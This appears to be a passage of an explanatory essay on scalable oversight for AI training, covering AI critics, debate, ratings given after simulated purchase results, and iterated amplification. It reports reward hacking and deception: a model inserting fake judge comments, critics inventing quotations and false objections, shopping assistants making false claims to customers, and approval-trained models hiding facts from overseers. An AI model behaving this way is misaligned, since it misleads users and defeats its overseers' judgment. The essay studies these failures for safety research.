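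Programmers preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The critic also found many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People who worked with the critic wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic by itself.

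McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one evaluator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second evaluator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers of problems that weren't real.

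The researchers didn't train a model on the improved ratings, so the study doesn't show how many errors that training would have removed. They assume that better ratings lead to better models, but they warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. For example, a critic that wrongly flags a programming style as unsafe could lead every evaluator to mark that style down.

A later paper, *RefCritic* (2025), instead rewards a critic when its critique helps another model improve its answer, which makes it harder for the critic to succeed just by sounding persuasive. Two such critics raised a model's performance on a difficult mathematics competition by 6.8 and 7.2 percent. The critiques improved answers at the time of use, without training the model on better ratings.

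Written critiques can also improve a reward model without changing any of the verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) used the same 60,000 comparisons each time and added human critiques to 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. Even 3,000 critiques improved the reward model, and more improved it further. A critique can show whether an answer won because it was correct or because it was long, which a verdict alone doesn't reveal. The reward model can then apply the same criteria to comparisons without critiques. This may give ratings an advantage in speed, since critiques for 5 percent of the comparisons improved the scoring of the rest.

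### Training the critic along with the model

A fixed critic has blind spots too, and an approval optimizer can learn to exploit them. In *debate*, the critic keeps learning along with the model it criticizes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker AI model judged whether each solution was correct. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique, and the critic earned a higher reward the lower the judge's confidence in the solution. A single model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques, while the judge stayed the same.

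With ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell. The model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. With debate, both the judge's verdicts and the model's solutions stayed accurate for much longer.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
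|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between ordinary training and training on true answers. The increase of 2 percentage points is small, and accuracy took longer to peak, partly because only half the training went into writing solutions. The main benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training, and stopping late would lose much of what the model had gained. In preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that a critic has to keep improving as the model does.

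The critic can exploit the judge as well. The judge favored long arguments, so when critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though this prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the other side reply made the verdicts more reliable, but the arguments remained poor. The researchers also mention a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections.

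An AI judge did all the evaluating, so the results may differ with human evaluators. Mathematics also has clear right answers, which makes a valid objection easier to recognize than in a dispute about something like career advice.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Evaluators can also give better ratings if they first see an answer's consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using shopping assistants that could read product records their customers couldn't. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In their method, a simulated customer first decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the result. For example, the customer might learn that a television lacks the 8K screen they wanted. The customer rates the assistant only after seeing this result.

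Before giving a rating, the customer therefore finds out from the purchase that a "yes" was false. The simulated results don't have to be perfect, because what the assistant says doesn't affect them. The simulation may sometimes be wrong about a screen, but praising the screen doesn't make that more likely.

The researchers recruited 200 people to test the trained assistants, half for each version. The participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

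| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product it was at most 1, and lower if a cheaper product would also have met the requirement. The two assistants got almost the same immediate rating, so a developer who relied on that rating would have missed the difference.

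This is strong evidence that the timing of ratings can matter a great deal, although the ratings used in training came from a simulated customer. The result of a purchase was easy to simulate because the records already contained the answer. For medical or career advice, someone would have to predict the results. Even in the shopping study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so ratings like theirs wouldn't penalize an assistant for wrongly claiming that no product was suitable.

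### Copying an assisted overseer or seeking her approval

Critics, debate and simulated results help an overseer judge answers, but AI assistance can also help her produce them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The overseer breaks a hard question into easier ones, has the current model answer those, and combines the results. The developer trains a new model on these assisted answers, and the overseer uses that model to help answer harder questions. The researchers tested the idea only on algorithmic problems.

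The new model can learn to copy the assisted overseer's answers (*imitative amplification*) or to win her approval (*approval-based amplification*). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two. With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification would produce a model that acts like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Each step in the tree is something a person would do, and the developer can choose and instruct the people. These people can still make mistakes, but no part of the tree searches for answers that will please them.

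In approval-based amplification, the people in the tree consult models that are each trained to win someone's approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because the models may exploit weaknesses in the approval. They may also learn to hide facts from their overseers.

Suppose an overseer splits a question into ten parts, and a convincing error in any part spoils the final answer. If the model makes such an error in 0.5 percent of its answers to the parts, about 5 percent of final answers are wrong. If she instead uses the highest-rated of four candidate answers for each part, and always prefers convincing errors, about 18 percent are wrong. AI help would have to let her recognize three quarters of the convincing errors to bring that back to 5 percent.

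Approval may be a better training signal than imitation if evaluating work is easier than producing it. A model trained for approval could also suggest an idea that no person would have thought of but that people recognize as good once they see it. However, Hubinger notes that it could suggest ideas that only sound good. If these take years to fail, the system will look better than it is in the meantime.

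If the assisted overseer becomes much more capable than the model, a model trained to imitate her won't be able to, and a bad copy of excellent work may be worse than simpler work done well. Christiano's block-stacking robot had the same problem, since it could reproduce only the human's failures. An approval optimizer doesn't need to match the overseer, because she can give the model's best work a higher rating.

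The overseer could simplify her demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child. She could then make them gradually harder, and go back a step or try a different explanation whenever the model stops learning. This might work for arithmetic, where a slower method gives the same answer. It's less promising when every method the model can follow gives a worse result. The overseer would also have to find out what the model can learn, which takes time and a way to measure its progress.

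Hubinger also describes a compromise in which the overseer rates an answer by how close it is to the one she would have given before seeing it. With unlimited training, this would lead to the same tree of people as imitation. It removes much of the reward for persuasion, but also loses good ideas she wouldn't have had herself.

Approval becomes unreliable when the overseer can't understand what she is judging. Having her judge plans before the AI carries them out can discourage manipulation, because she would reject a plan to deceive her even if it would please her later. But if the AI proposes a chemical process based on reactions that no chemist has studied, she can't tell whether it is safe. An AI system also considers far more plans than a person could check, so a learned model of her judgment would have to check most of them. That model couldn't assess the chemistry either, and it might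 make further mistakes.

Assistance may help the overseer if the AI can break its plan into steps she can check, but some plans may depend on knowledge that would take her years to acquire. Imitation doesn't solve this problem either, because she can't demonstrate chemistry she doesn't understand.

### Testing both routes directly

None of these studies gave the same help to demonstrators and evaluators and then compared the resulting models. Ye and colleagues came closest, but they compared two uses of the same kind of ratings, and nobody in their study became better at writing demonstrations.

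A direct test could use programming tasks with a full set of hidden tests. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to write programs or to review a model's programs, and give half of each group a tool that checks code on very large inputs. Everyone would work the same number of hours. The researchers would then train a copy of the same base policy on the work of each of the four groups, and use the hidden tests to measure how much the tool reduced the trained policies' errors when programmers wrote programs and when they reviewed them.

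They would also need to vary the conditions that mattered so much in the opening example: the share of demonstrations written with the tool (10, 50 or 100 percent) and the number of candidates from which the highest-rated is chosen (4, 16 or 64). Another group of reviewers could use the tool only to discard bad demonstrations. The reviewers should also rate the newly trained models' programs, to show whether training has replaced the old errors with others that the tool doesn't catch.

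If the example is realistic, the tool will remove a smaller share of the errors as the number of candidates grows. If the share is nearly as large with 64 candidates as with 4, the reviewers who used the tool probably had few blind spots left for selection to exploit.
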